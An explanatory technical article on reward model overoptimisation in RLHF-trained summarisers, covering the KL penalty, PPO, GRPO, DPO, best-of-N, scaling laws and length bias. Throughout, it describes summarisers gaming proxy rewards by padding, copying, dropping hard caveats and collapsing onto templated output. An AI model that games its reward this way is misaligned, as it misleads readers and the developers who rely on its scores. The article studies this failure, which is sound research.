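# Reward model overoptimisation and metric gaming in long-document summarisation

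## How summarisers are trained with a reward

Automatic summarisation produces a short text that contains the essential content of a longer one. Developers commonly build a summariser from a language model in two stages. They first train the model to imitate human-written summaries. Then they have it write its own, score each attempt with a program, and adjust the model so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. This second stage is called reinforcement learning, and the score is called the reward.

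Ideally, the reward would be the judgement of a careful reader who knows the source. Nobody can hire such readers to grade the million or so summaries that a training run may produce, so developers use a cheaper score, called a proxy reward. The judgement it stands in for is called the gold standard. A summariser can raise its proxy reward by writing better summaries, but also by padding, copying, leaving out whatever is hard to get right, or repeating words that happen to score well.

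### One training run

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI ran the classic experiment, reported in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They collected 123,169 Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary labelled TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), and trained a language model to predict those summaries one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. This produced a usable supervised summariser. However, they argued that the training objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym, and that it pushes the model to imitate poor human summaries as well as good ones.

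Paid labellers read a post and two summaries of it, then chose the better summary. The researchers told them to give more weight to clarity and capturing the essence of the post than to concision and style. The published dataset holds 64,832 of these choices, which are noisy. On one subset, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

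The reward model turns these choices into a score. It starts as a copy of the supervised summariser with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Write $r_\theta(x,y)$ for the number it gives to summary $y$ of source $x$, $y_w$ for the summary the labeler preferred and $y_l$ for the other one. Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

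The loss function subtracts the loser's score from the winner's, converts the gap into a probability that a person would pick the winner, and penalises the model when that probability is low. The loss is 0.13 when the winner scores 2 points higher, which corresponds to a probability of 88%, and 2.13 when the winner scores 2 points lower.

The loss depends only on differences between the scores of summaries of the same source, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. More troublingly, the reward model can lower the loss by using any feature that separates preferred summaries from rejected ones, whether or not that feature was the reason for the labeler's choice. If the better summaries in the data also tend to be longer, the model will score summaries partly by length.

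Reinforcement learning comes last. The model in training, called the policy and written $\pi$, begins as the supervised summariser. A frozen copy, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, stays beside it for comparison. The aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r_\theta(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big),$$

which is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies. The divergence is the average, over summaries the policy writes, of $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows when the policy often writes things that the reference policy would almost never write.

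Stiennon and colleagues used this KL penalty to stop the policy collapsing onto one kind of summary and to keep its summaries close to those the reward model was trained on. They set $\beta$ to 0.05 in their main runs, which ended 14 to 18 nats (units of natural logarithm) from the reference policy. Multiplying these figures gives a penalty of 0.7 to 0.9 points of reward per summary at the end of training. The penalty measures only distance from the reference policy, so a bad summary can still receive a small penalty.

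Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still gives the same three steps as the basic pipeline, although current models go through many more rounds of training around them. He calls the KL penalty the most popular restraint as of 2026.

### What different methods do with the score

Stiennon and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The reward arrives only when the summary is complete, so PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward from the text so far. PPO makes a summary's tokens more likely if the reward exceeds the prediction and less likely if it falls short. It also limits how far each update can move the policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that this limit is measured from a recent version of the policy. It therefore controls how fast the policy changes, while the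 KL penalty controls how far it moves in total.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the critic, which is often as large as the policy itself. For each source the policy writes a group of $G$ summaries with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the signal for summary $i$ as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

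Training makes a summary more likely if its reward is above the average for its group. The KL term is part of the training objective, separate from the reward. This method saves memory but adds noise, which shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{G}$, where $G$ is the group size, according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from a known result: the policy that maximises reward minus $\beta$ times KL is the reference policy with each summary's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled to sum to one. Turned round, this says that the reward equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the source. That term cancels when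 one subtracts the loser's reward from the winner's, so the reward-model loss becomes a loss on the policy itself:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The proxy has not gone away. It now sits inside the policy, and it fits the same human choices with the same accidental regularities.

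The simplest method, best-of-N sampling, changes no weights. It draws $N$ summaries, scores them and keeps the top one. Its divergence from the starting model has a closed formula, $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which gives 1.2 nats for $N=8$ and 5.2 for $N=512$. This makes the method convenient for studying what a score selects.

### Kinds of proxy reward

One kind of proxy is a reward model trained on human comparisons. An older kind measures a summary's overlap with a human-written reference summary. The standard example is ROUGE, which does not compare the summary with the source document. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed. Dividing the matches by the length of the reference gives recall, dividing by the length of the summary gives precision,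 and the F1 score combines the two.

Source-support checkers need no reference summary. A checker labels each sentence of the summary as supported by the source or not, and the share of supported sentences becomes a faithfulness reward.

The last family of rewards uses another model to evaluate the summary. An AI judge reads the summary, often against a list of criteria, and returns a score or a preference. A downstream-task reward is less direct. A second model performs a task, such as answering questions, using only the summary, and its performance is the reward. In *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, the task is to predict what a user will do from a summary of that user's data.

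In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe human-trained reward models, AI judges and programmatic checks as lossy compression. Each reduces the many qualities people value in a text to a single number, so texts of very different worth can receive the same reward.

An invented case shows how the families come apart. An auditor publishes a 40-page report on a city's water company. The executive summary on page 2 announces that leakage fell by a fifth in three years. Page 31 adds that the company changed its method of measurement in the second year, so that much of the fall may not be real. Three summaries are on offer:

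- The padded one runs to 400 words. It gives the headline finding three times in different phrasings, adds remarks on the importance of water infrastructure, and omits page 31.
- The copied one is 200 words lifted from the executive summary, also without page 31.
- The good one takes 180 words of its own to report both the fall and the reason to doubt it.

A careful reader of all 40 pages picks the good summary. To compare the summaries using ROUGE, suppose the reference is a 150-word press notice based on the executive summary, and that it shares 95 words with the padded summary, 90 with the copied one and 60 with the good one.

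| Proxy reward | Top score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Preference model with a bias towards length | Padded | It looks the most thorough |
| ROUGE-1 recall | Padded | 0.63, against 0.60 copied and 0.40 good |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | Copied | 0.51, against 0.36 good and 0.35 padded |
| Source-support checker | Copied | 8 of 8 sentences pass, against 17 of 18 padded and 8 of 9 good |
| AI judge that sees only the summaries | Padded | Nothing reveals the omission |
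| Quiz answered from the summary | Depends on the quiz | The good one wins only if a question touches page 31 |

The good summary loses a point with the checker because one of its sentences combines information from pages 2 and 31, and no single passage supports the whole sentence. If these three summaries formed a GRPO group under that checker, their signals would be +1.2 for the copied one, 0 for the padded one and −1.2 for the good one, so training would make the best of the three less likely.

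### When a fault counts as gaming

The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its usual wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

There is a mild version and a severe one. For the mild version, suppose that a proxy score is true quality plus independent random noise, both normally distributed around zero. Gao and colleagues show that a summary with score $s$ then has an expected quality of

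$$s \cdot \frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(noise)}}.$$

If the noise varies as much as quality does, half of any gain in score is real, so a higher score still means a better summary on average. In the experiments, however, the gold-standard score eventually fell while the proxy score kept rising. This kind of noise cannot cause such a fall, so either the noise is distributed differently or there is another cause, such as a feature that raises the score while lowering quality.

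Overoptimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold standard falls. It is a property of a training run, so it cannot be identified from a single summary. Metric gaming, which many writers call reward hacking, means raising a proxy reward through a feature that does not make the summary better. It can begin long before overoptimisation, because real improvements may outweigh it early in training. Wang and colleagues use "reward hacking" more narrowly, for cases where the true objective gets worse. Length exploitation is metric gaming by making summaries longer or shorter. Greater length alone is not gaming, since the extra words may cover things that a reader needs.

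Not every fault in a summary is gaming. If the good summary of the water report gets the year of publication wrong, that is an ordinary error, because no proxy in the table rewards it. The missing caveat from page 31 is harder to classify. Leaving it out raises the score under the support checker, which deducts a point for the difficult sentence but nothing for its absence. But if the supervised summariser dropped such caveats just as often before it was trained against the checker, the reward failed to correct the fault but did not cause it. Calling a fault gaming therefore requires evidence that the reward favours it, and blaming training requires evidence that the fault became more common under that reward.

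Summarisers do not always exploit a weakness in their reward. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes a summariser whose reward included a score for staying on topic, which a model might raise by repeating topic words. Two of the researchers read 200 randomly chosen summaries and did not find this pattern. They attributed this partly to a second reward term that penalised length.

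### Short posts and long documents

A long document here is a source of several thousand words or more: a report, a judgment, a patient's record, a book. The classic experiments did not use long documents. Stiennon and colleagues discarded posts longer than 512 tokens, roughly 400 words, and kept summaries under 48 tokens. About two thirds of the posts were about relationships. Gao and colleagues used general instructions as prompts, not summarisation in particular, and used a large reward model in place of human judges.

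The difference in length affects the gold standard as well as the summariser. A labeler can read a 400-word post in two minutes and notice what a summary has left out. At 450 words a page, the water report is 18,000 words long and takes over an hour to read. A reward model with a short input window may not receive page 31. Stiennon and colleagues named tasks whose outputs people cannot easily evaluate as the harder, unsolved problem.

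## What the KL penalty restrains and what it lets through

How much gaming remains under the KL penalty depends on the coefficient $\beta$, how often the reference policy already writes gamed summaries, and how much extra reward those summaries earn. A short derivation relates these three quantities.

### The optimum of the penalised objective

Write $J(\pi)$ for the penalised objective on a single source $x$. DPO rests on a known formula for the policy that maximises it, in which $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one:

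$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}.$$

To see why this is the maximum, solve the formula for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective, which leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(y\mid x)\big).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy under the penalty.

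Suppose the supervised summariser pads 1% of its summaries, and the reward model scores every padded summary exactly 2 points higher than every unpadded one. At $\beta = 0.5$ the formula multiplies the odds of padding by $e^4$, or about 55, raising its probability from 1% to 36%. At $\beta = 0.2$ the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and more than 99% of summaries are padded.

The KL penalty suppresses rare kinds of summary less than one might expect, because the reward advantage needed to overcome it grows only with the logarithm of their rarity. At $\beta = 0.05$, a kind of summary that the reference policy writes once in a million attempts needs an advantage of only 0.69 points to make up half of what the optimal policy writes. Stiennon and colleagues, who used that value, list edits of a few words that changed their reward model's score by 0.5 to 1 point.

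Quality appears nowhere in the formula. If a good summary and a gamed one have the same reward and the same reference probability, the optimal policy writes them equally often. Raising $\beta$ can also swap one exploit for another. Suppose that 20% of the reference policy's summaries are copied and score 1.2 points above the ordinary ones, while 1% are padded and score 2 points above them:

| $\beta$ | Padded | Copied | Ordinary |
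|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1% | 20% | 79% |
| 1 | 5% | 43% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 62% | 22% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 27% | 0.3% |

Raising $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.5 removes most of the padding but more than doubles copying. These are the shares a perfect optimiser would reach, and real training usually stops short of them.

### What labellers thought as the policy drifted

In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimise a summariser against a reward model before the scores became useless. They trained policies with PPO against an earlier version of their reward model, at several values of $\beta$, and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries of the same Reddit posts. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, human preference diverged from the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two were anti-correlated.

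Three of these runs started from the same supervised model and used the same reward model, so comparing them shows the effect of $\beta$ alone. The last column is the product of the first two.

| $\beta$ | KL from the supervised model (nats) | Penalty paid (points of reward) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| 0.07 | 9.4 | 0.66 |
| 0.05 | 19.0 | 0.95 |

The policy's divergence from the reference is sensitive to the KL coefficient $\beta$. Halving $\beta$ multiplied the divergence by five. If the reference policy's scores are normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$, the closed-form optimal policy has a KL divergence of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, so halving $\beta$ should multiply it by four.

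The researchers also published summaries from a policy that had drifted about 250 nats. For a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics, the summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" The other samples follow nearly the same template of somebody stubbornly doing something, three question marks, the phrase "negatively effecting" and a plea for help. Stiennon and colleagues remark that these summaries still convey the rough gist of the post. They are also a clear case of the collapse onto one kind of summary that the penalty was meant to prevent.

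As a second defence, the team sent summaries from the three penalised policies back to the labellers and trained the final reward model on their judgements. These included more than 8,000 pairs in which the policy trained at 0.07 or 0.05 had written both summaries. Fresh labels give the reward model examples from a wider range of summaries.

### Why equal KL does not mean equal optimisation

The closed formula for the divergence of best-of-N sampling comes from a short calculation. Take a summary drawn from the reference policy and let $u$ be the share of all possible draws that score lower. For a single draw, $u$ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. For the best of $N$ draws its density is $Nu^{N-1}$, so, if no two summaries tie,

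$$D_{\text{KL}} = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\log\left(N u^{N-1}\right)du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

This grows very slowly. Gao and colleagues had to go up to 60,000 candidates per prompt to reach 10 nats.

PPO uses far more KL than best-of-N to reach the same result. When Stiennon and colleagues compared best-of-N and PPO policies with equal average reward, labellers found the two about equally good, but the PPO policy was farther from the supervised model. Gao and colleagues also found that both the early improvement and the later decline took more KL with PPO.

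Best-of-N chooses among the reference policy's own summaries by score alone. PPO changes the policy step by step and picks up changes that do not raise the score. If the reference policy begins one summary in fifty with "The author", and a PPO run drifts into beginning all of them that way, that habit adds $\log 50 = 3.9$ nats of KL divergence and may not raise the score at all. Best-of-128 also has a KL divergence of 3.9 nats, but all of it comes from selecting the highest-scoring summary.

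A KL budget that proved safe for one method does not carry over to another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and best-of-N look more alike in plots of gold score against proxy score. In these plots, reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold than best-of-N but peaks at a higher gold score.

### The shape of the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues drew whole curves by training proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the choices of their stand-in for human judges, a 6-billion-parameter reward model. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, two formulas described the gold score (the constants are renamed here to avoid confusion with the penalty coefficient):

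$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The square root comes from the closed-form optimum. When scores are normally distributed, this optimum raises the average score by $\sigma^2/\beta$ at a KL of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, so the gain is $\sigma\sqrt{2D_{\text{KL}}}$. Each extra point of reward therefore requires more divergence than the last. The constant $a$ measures how much of this gain is real at first, and $b$ measures how quickly the exploitation of errors reduces that share.

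Setting the derivatives to zero puts the peak at $d = a/(2b)$ for best-of-N and at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning. The whole gain has vanished by four times the peak's KL under best-of-N, and by $e^2$, or about 7.4, times under reinforcement learning. The researchers settled on the best-of-N formula using data up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results at 60,000. They warn that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails near $d=0$, where its slope is infinite.

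Larger reward models had a smaller $b$. Policy size mattered less than expected, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same KL. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods such as DPO, with an AI judge's preferences in place of the gold score.

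Gao and colleagues then varied the KL penalty. At a given KL divergence from the initial policy, penalised runs had a higher proxy score than unpenalised ones but no measurable gain in gold score. The penalty acted like early stopping, ending the run at a lower KL on the same curve of gold score against KL. The researchers add that this finding may be particularly sensitive to their training settings, and their experiments were not specific to summarisation.

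If this holds for summarisers, a developer who can measure true quality during training could drop the KL penalty and stop training when quality peaks. Most developers of long-document summarisers cannot measure quality often enough to do this, so they have to choose $\beta$ without knowing where the peak is.

### A case where the penalty helped

Early stopping is still useful when a run would not otherwise stop. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained summarisers with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit data. One set of runs used the ordinary KL penalty, and the other replaced it with an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output and needs no reference policy. GPT-4o-mini judged the results against human-written summaries.

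At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the runs with a well-tuned KL penalty stayed stable, while the entropy runs overoptimised at all three model sizes. Smaller learning rates prevented this in the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models, but the 2.8-billion model overoptimised even at $5\times10^{-8}$ with every entropy coefficient tested, and it never beat the supervised summariser. Tightening PPO's limit on the size of each update to $10^{-4}$ did not prevent overoptimisation either.

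Çağatan and Akgün attribute the difference to a restoring force in the KL term, which grows as the policy drifts and pulls it back. The entropy bonus instead rewards the policy for writing text it assigns low probability, so drifting into strange text can raise the bonus further. To check this, they reversed the sign of the entropy term and changed nothing else. That fixed the problem in the 1-billion-parameter model at the higher learning rate but not in the 2.8-billion-parameter one, so the explanation is plausible but probably incomplete.

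These results fit the early-stopping view better than they first appear to. In the 1-billion model, a small learning rate with no entropy bonus did about as well as the best entropy run, which suggests that the benefit came from slow movement. The KL runs also eventually overoptimised when the researchers relaxed the coefficient. The two studies disagree about how much divergence is safe. Gao and colleagues found nearly the same peak for two policy sizes, whereas Çağatan and Akgün saw the 2.8-billion model collapse at divergences where the other two did not. Çağatan and Akgün ran each configuration only once, so some of this may be chance.

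One proposal replaces the KL penalty with a chi-squared divergence, which rises much faster when the policy assigns high probability to text that the reference policy rarely produces. Çağatan and Akgün tried it and could not reproduce the reported benefit.

### How much drift the preference data can support

A reward model trained on more comparisons should stay reliable over a wider region. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much wider. They imagine a large pool of responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, no method can gain more than

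$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of the pool that can serve as an answer to a given prompt.

The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and carry no information about any others. The best possible choice is therefore the top response among those that appear in the data and suit the prompt, and the largest of $n$ normal draws grows only as $\sqrt{2\log n}$. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log(pM)$, more divergence adds no real gain and leaves room to exploit the proxy's errors.

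In this model, collecting more comparisons raises the useful KL budget only slightly. Doubling them adds 0.7 nats, and collecting ten times as many adds 2.3. For the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues published, $\log M$ is 11.1 nats. This is not a recommended setting for PPO, because much of PPO's KL comes from changes that don't affect the score.

The experiments support the slow growth. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled up to 300,000 response pairs, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from the labels. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, against 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. A curve in plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the data barely distinguish the two logarithmic forms. The pattern also held when noise reversed about a third of the labels.

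Aouad and colleagues used best-of-N and imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses per prompt with the closed-form optimum, without training a policy. Their prompts covered code, mathematics and other topics, so applying the result to long documents is an inference. A KL penalty also cannot help a policy that follows a score with almost no information in it. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, so a team with only 1,000 comparisons of report summaries could have this problem even though its $\log M$ of 6.9 nats seems tolerable.

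### When a small divergence is no protection

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can go wrong even while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true quality and $X$ is the proxy's error. The result depends on how often $X$ takes extreme values. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

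Suppose the reference policy's reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, a heavy tail. One summary in a million then scores above 1,000. A policy that produces such summaries 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, raises its average reward by about 10 points or more with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. If it instead produces summaries scoring above a million 0.001% of the time, the gain is again at least 10 points, and the KL divergence falls to 0.00015 nats.

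This trick fails with a light tail. If the chance of exceeding $t$ is $e^{-t}$, the same two moves each require about 10 nats of KL divergence, because the extreme summaries are much rarer to begin with.

In the heavy-tailed case, the policy writes almost exactly what the reference policy would write, so true quality hardly changes while the reward can rise without limit. The theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, as most summarisation rewards do, and has a finite average under the reference policy. The claim about quality also assumes that $V$ is light-tailed.

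By contrast, if $X$ and $V$ are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true quality of the optimal policy without limit. Independence is the doubtful assumption, and Kwa and colleagues concede that it seems to fail in practice. In summarisation, a longer summary can cover more of the source and also receive undeserved reward for its length, so quality and error move together.

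Kwa and colleagues tested whether two real reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, have heavy-tailed rewards. In most samples the rewards looked roughly normally distributed, although the larger model gave ambiguous results on random tokens. They also ran an automated search for token sequences with extreme rewards. The best one scored 1.9 points above the average of a chat model's output, but the chat model was so unlikely to write it that using it 1% of the time would raise the KL divergence by 13 nats and the average reward by about 0.02 points. The texts in this search were only 133 tokens long.

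The theorem shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that training usually produces them. A bounded reward rules them out. The share of supported sentences and the ROUGE score both lie between 0 and 1, so neither can have a heavy tail. Ordinary gaming, however, doesn't require extreme reward values. In the water-company example, the source checker passed 8 of 8 sentences in the copied summary and 8 of 9 in the good one. The gap is only 0.11, yet at $\beta = 0.05$ the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the copied summary against the good one by about nine.

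### What summary length does to the penalty

The probability of a summary is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model is a sum over tokens. Stiennon and colleagues penalised the whole sum. If a policy drifts by 0.05 nats per token, the sum is 2.5 nats for a 50-token summary and 25 nats for a 500-token summary. Implementations of GRPO commonly average over tokens instead, which gives 0.05 nats for both.

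When the KL penalty is summed over tokens, it is risky to reuse a value of $\beta$ from short summaries on long ones. The final 1.3-billion-parameter policy of Stiennon and colleagues had drifted 18 nats over fewer than 48 tokens, or at least 0.38 nats per token. At the same rate, a 500-token summary would reach 188 nats. With $\beta = 0.05$, the penalty would rise from 0.9 to 9.4 points of reward, while the reward model would still give one score per summary. The penalty would therefore hold the longer summariser much closer to its reference policy, which could make its summaries better or worse.

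Not all gaming takes the form of steady drift. A policy may make one unusual choice early on, for instance an opening sentence that commits it to a padded style, and then continue just as the reference policy would have continued from there. It pays for the choice once. For a style that the reference policy adopts one time in a hundred, the price is $\log 100 = 4.6$ nats:

| Cost in nats | Summed, 50 tokens | Summed, 500 tokens | Averaged, 50 tokens | Averaged, 500 tokens |
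|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady drift of 0.05 per token | 2.5 | 25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| One switch to a 1-in-100 style | 4.6 | 4.6 | 0.092 | 0.0092 |

A summed penalty, then, grows with departures from the reference policy rather than with length itself, so even long filler adds almost nothing to the penalty if the reference policy would also have written it at that point. Under an averaged penalty, the switch adds a tenth as much in the longer summary. These conclusions come from arithmetic, and none of the experiments above compared the two penalties on long summaries.

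The KL penalty has no term for the length of the source. Suppose the supervised summariser omits the caveat on page 31 of the water report 70% of the time. Training it to always omit the caveat adds $\log(1/0.7) = 0.36$ nats of KL divergence, which at $\beta = 0.05$ lowers the reward by less than 0.02 points. Training it to always include the caveat adds $\log(1/0.3) = 1.2$ nats, more than three times as much.

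## Length exploitation

A policy can lengthen its summaries with little increase in KL divergence, because a supervised summariser already writes some long ones. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) calls verbosity the most common pattern of reward hacking in practice. But most of the evidence comes from chat and question answering, and some rewards make summaries shorter.

### How a taste for coverage becomes a taste for length

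Length exploitation begins with a reasonable preference for summaries that cover the important points, since a longer summary has room for more of them. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers rate summaries of Reddit posts for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The policies trained on human feedback beat the supervised ones on all four, especially coverage. Labellers sometimes preferred a summary with an error because it covered more. In one example the researchers highlighted, the post described a bride-to-be's worries. One summary mentioned both the dress shopping and the bridal party but misdescribed how she felt about the dresses. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four labellers chose the first and three chose the second.

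In one study of news summarisation, labellers rated the first three sentences of an article above the human-written reference summary, by 6.23 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale. The three sentences were about 50% longer, at 475 characters to 314. A regression estimated that they would have scored 5.68 at the references' length, so length accounts for 0.55 of the 0.69-point gap. The researchers also read the 20 cases in which labellers had most strongly favoured the opening sentences. In 13 the reference summary omitted a key point, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. Labellers evidently had better reasons than length for their preferences, even though length predicted their ratings.

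The reward model is trained on labellers' choices without their reasons. Suppose that summaries come in two lengths and that the longer one wins 60% of comparisons, always on merit. A reward model that could detect only length would minimise its loss by scoring the longer summary $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ points higher. The optimal policy at $\beta = 0.05$ would then multiply the odds of a long summary by $e^{0.41/0.05}$, or more than 3,000. If the reference policy wrote both lengths equally often, the optimal policy would write long summaries almost every time, although labellers preferred the short one in 40% of comparisons.

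Real reward models detect more than length, but length is unusually easy to learn. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models and policies on three tasks, none of them summarisation:

| | Web questions | Technical questions | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won by the longer answer | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
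| Average tokens before and after training | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The comparisons favoured longer answers only slightly, but the reward correlated strongly with length. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward model's confidence on each training pair. On most pairs it stayed near zero. Where the model became confident, it usually favoured the longer answer, both when it was right and when it was wrong. A small set of easy pairs may therefore have shaped much of the reward.

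For the last row of the table, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each band. The rest of the gain came from answers moving into longer bands. The technical answers started close to the length limit, which may explain why length contributed less to their gain.

The team then discarded the learned reward and trained policies on length alone, with a score of $1 - |L/L^* - 1|$ for an answer of $L$ tokens and a target of $L^*$. Simulated annotators preferred these policies to the supervised model 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three tasks, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for policies trained on the learned reward. Picking the longest of eight supervised answers worked on the technical questions but did little on the other two tasks, even though the answers it picked were longer. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty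 blocked repetitive filler, so the policy had to reach its target length with more descriptive text. The annotators were language models and may have had a length bias of their own. The result may also carry over poorly to summaries, which can add only what the source contains.

### What length was worth on short posts

Stiennon and colleagues tried to limit length exploitation by keeping only posts whose human-written summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens. Their policies still learned to write summaries longer than the human-written ones. Adjusting for length lowered the policies' preference score against those summaries by about 5 points, to roughly 65% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model. Length also explained about a third of that model's lead over the supervised summariser of the same size. The reward model contributed to the extra length because it undervalued edits that improved a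 summary by shortening it.

The adjustment removes the benefit of useful extra words along with that of padding, so those 5 points are not a measure of gaming. In one published example, the trained policy summarises a post by a nervous young man and includes two useful details that the supervised summary omits: this is his first ever date, and he will cycle to the beach. The same summary also contains padding, since it ends with "Thanks!"

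Correcting for length does not prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) added a length term to the DPO objective and tested it on the same Reddit data with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The corrected model won more often at a given length, but its win rate still rose and then fell as the KL budget grew. The correction may have made the fall worse, and at small KL budgets the corrected model did worse than the uncorrected one. DPO on these data evidently also overfits to features other than length.

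The same experiments weaken the case for using the KL penalty to control length. The researchers measured how well summary length alone predicted DPO's implicit reward, $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, across several model sizes and training checkpoints. Length predicted the reward better in the 1-billion-parameter model than in larger ones, and better at small KL budgets than at large ones. They suggest that a model with little capacity or a small KL budget relies on the simplest feature available. Some correlation is expected because the log-ratio is a sum over tokens, but that does not explain why the correlation was stronger at small budgets. A tight KL penalty may limit how long summaries become and still leave length as the main thing the model has learned.

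### Rewards that shorten summaries

Adding a sentence to a summary never lowers a recall reward, because the sentence either matches more of the reference or leaves the score unchanged. Precision rises only if the new sentence matches at a higher rate than the existing text, so a summariser trained on precision alone scores best by keeping only the few words most likely to match the reference.

The F1 score is often treated as the neutral choice. With $M$ matched words, a reference of $R$ words and a summary of $S$ words, $F_1 = 2M/(R+S)$. Adding $k$ words with $m$ new matches raises the score whenever

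$$\frac{m}{k} > \frac{F_1}{2}.$$

The copied summary of the water company's report had an F1 of 0.51. Adding a sentence would raise that score if just over a quarter of the sentence's words were new matches, and common words such as "the" and "of" can supply some of them. Adding sentences therefore raises F1 until the proportion of new matches in each one falls below half the current score, whether or not a reader needs them.

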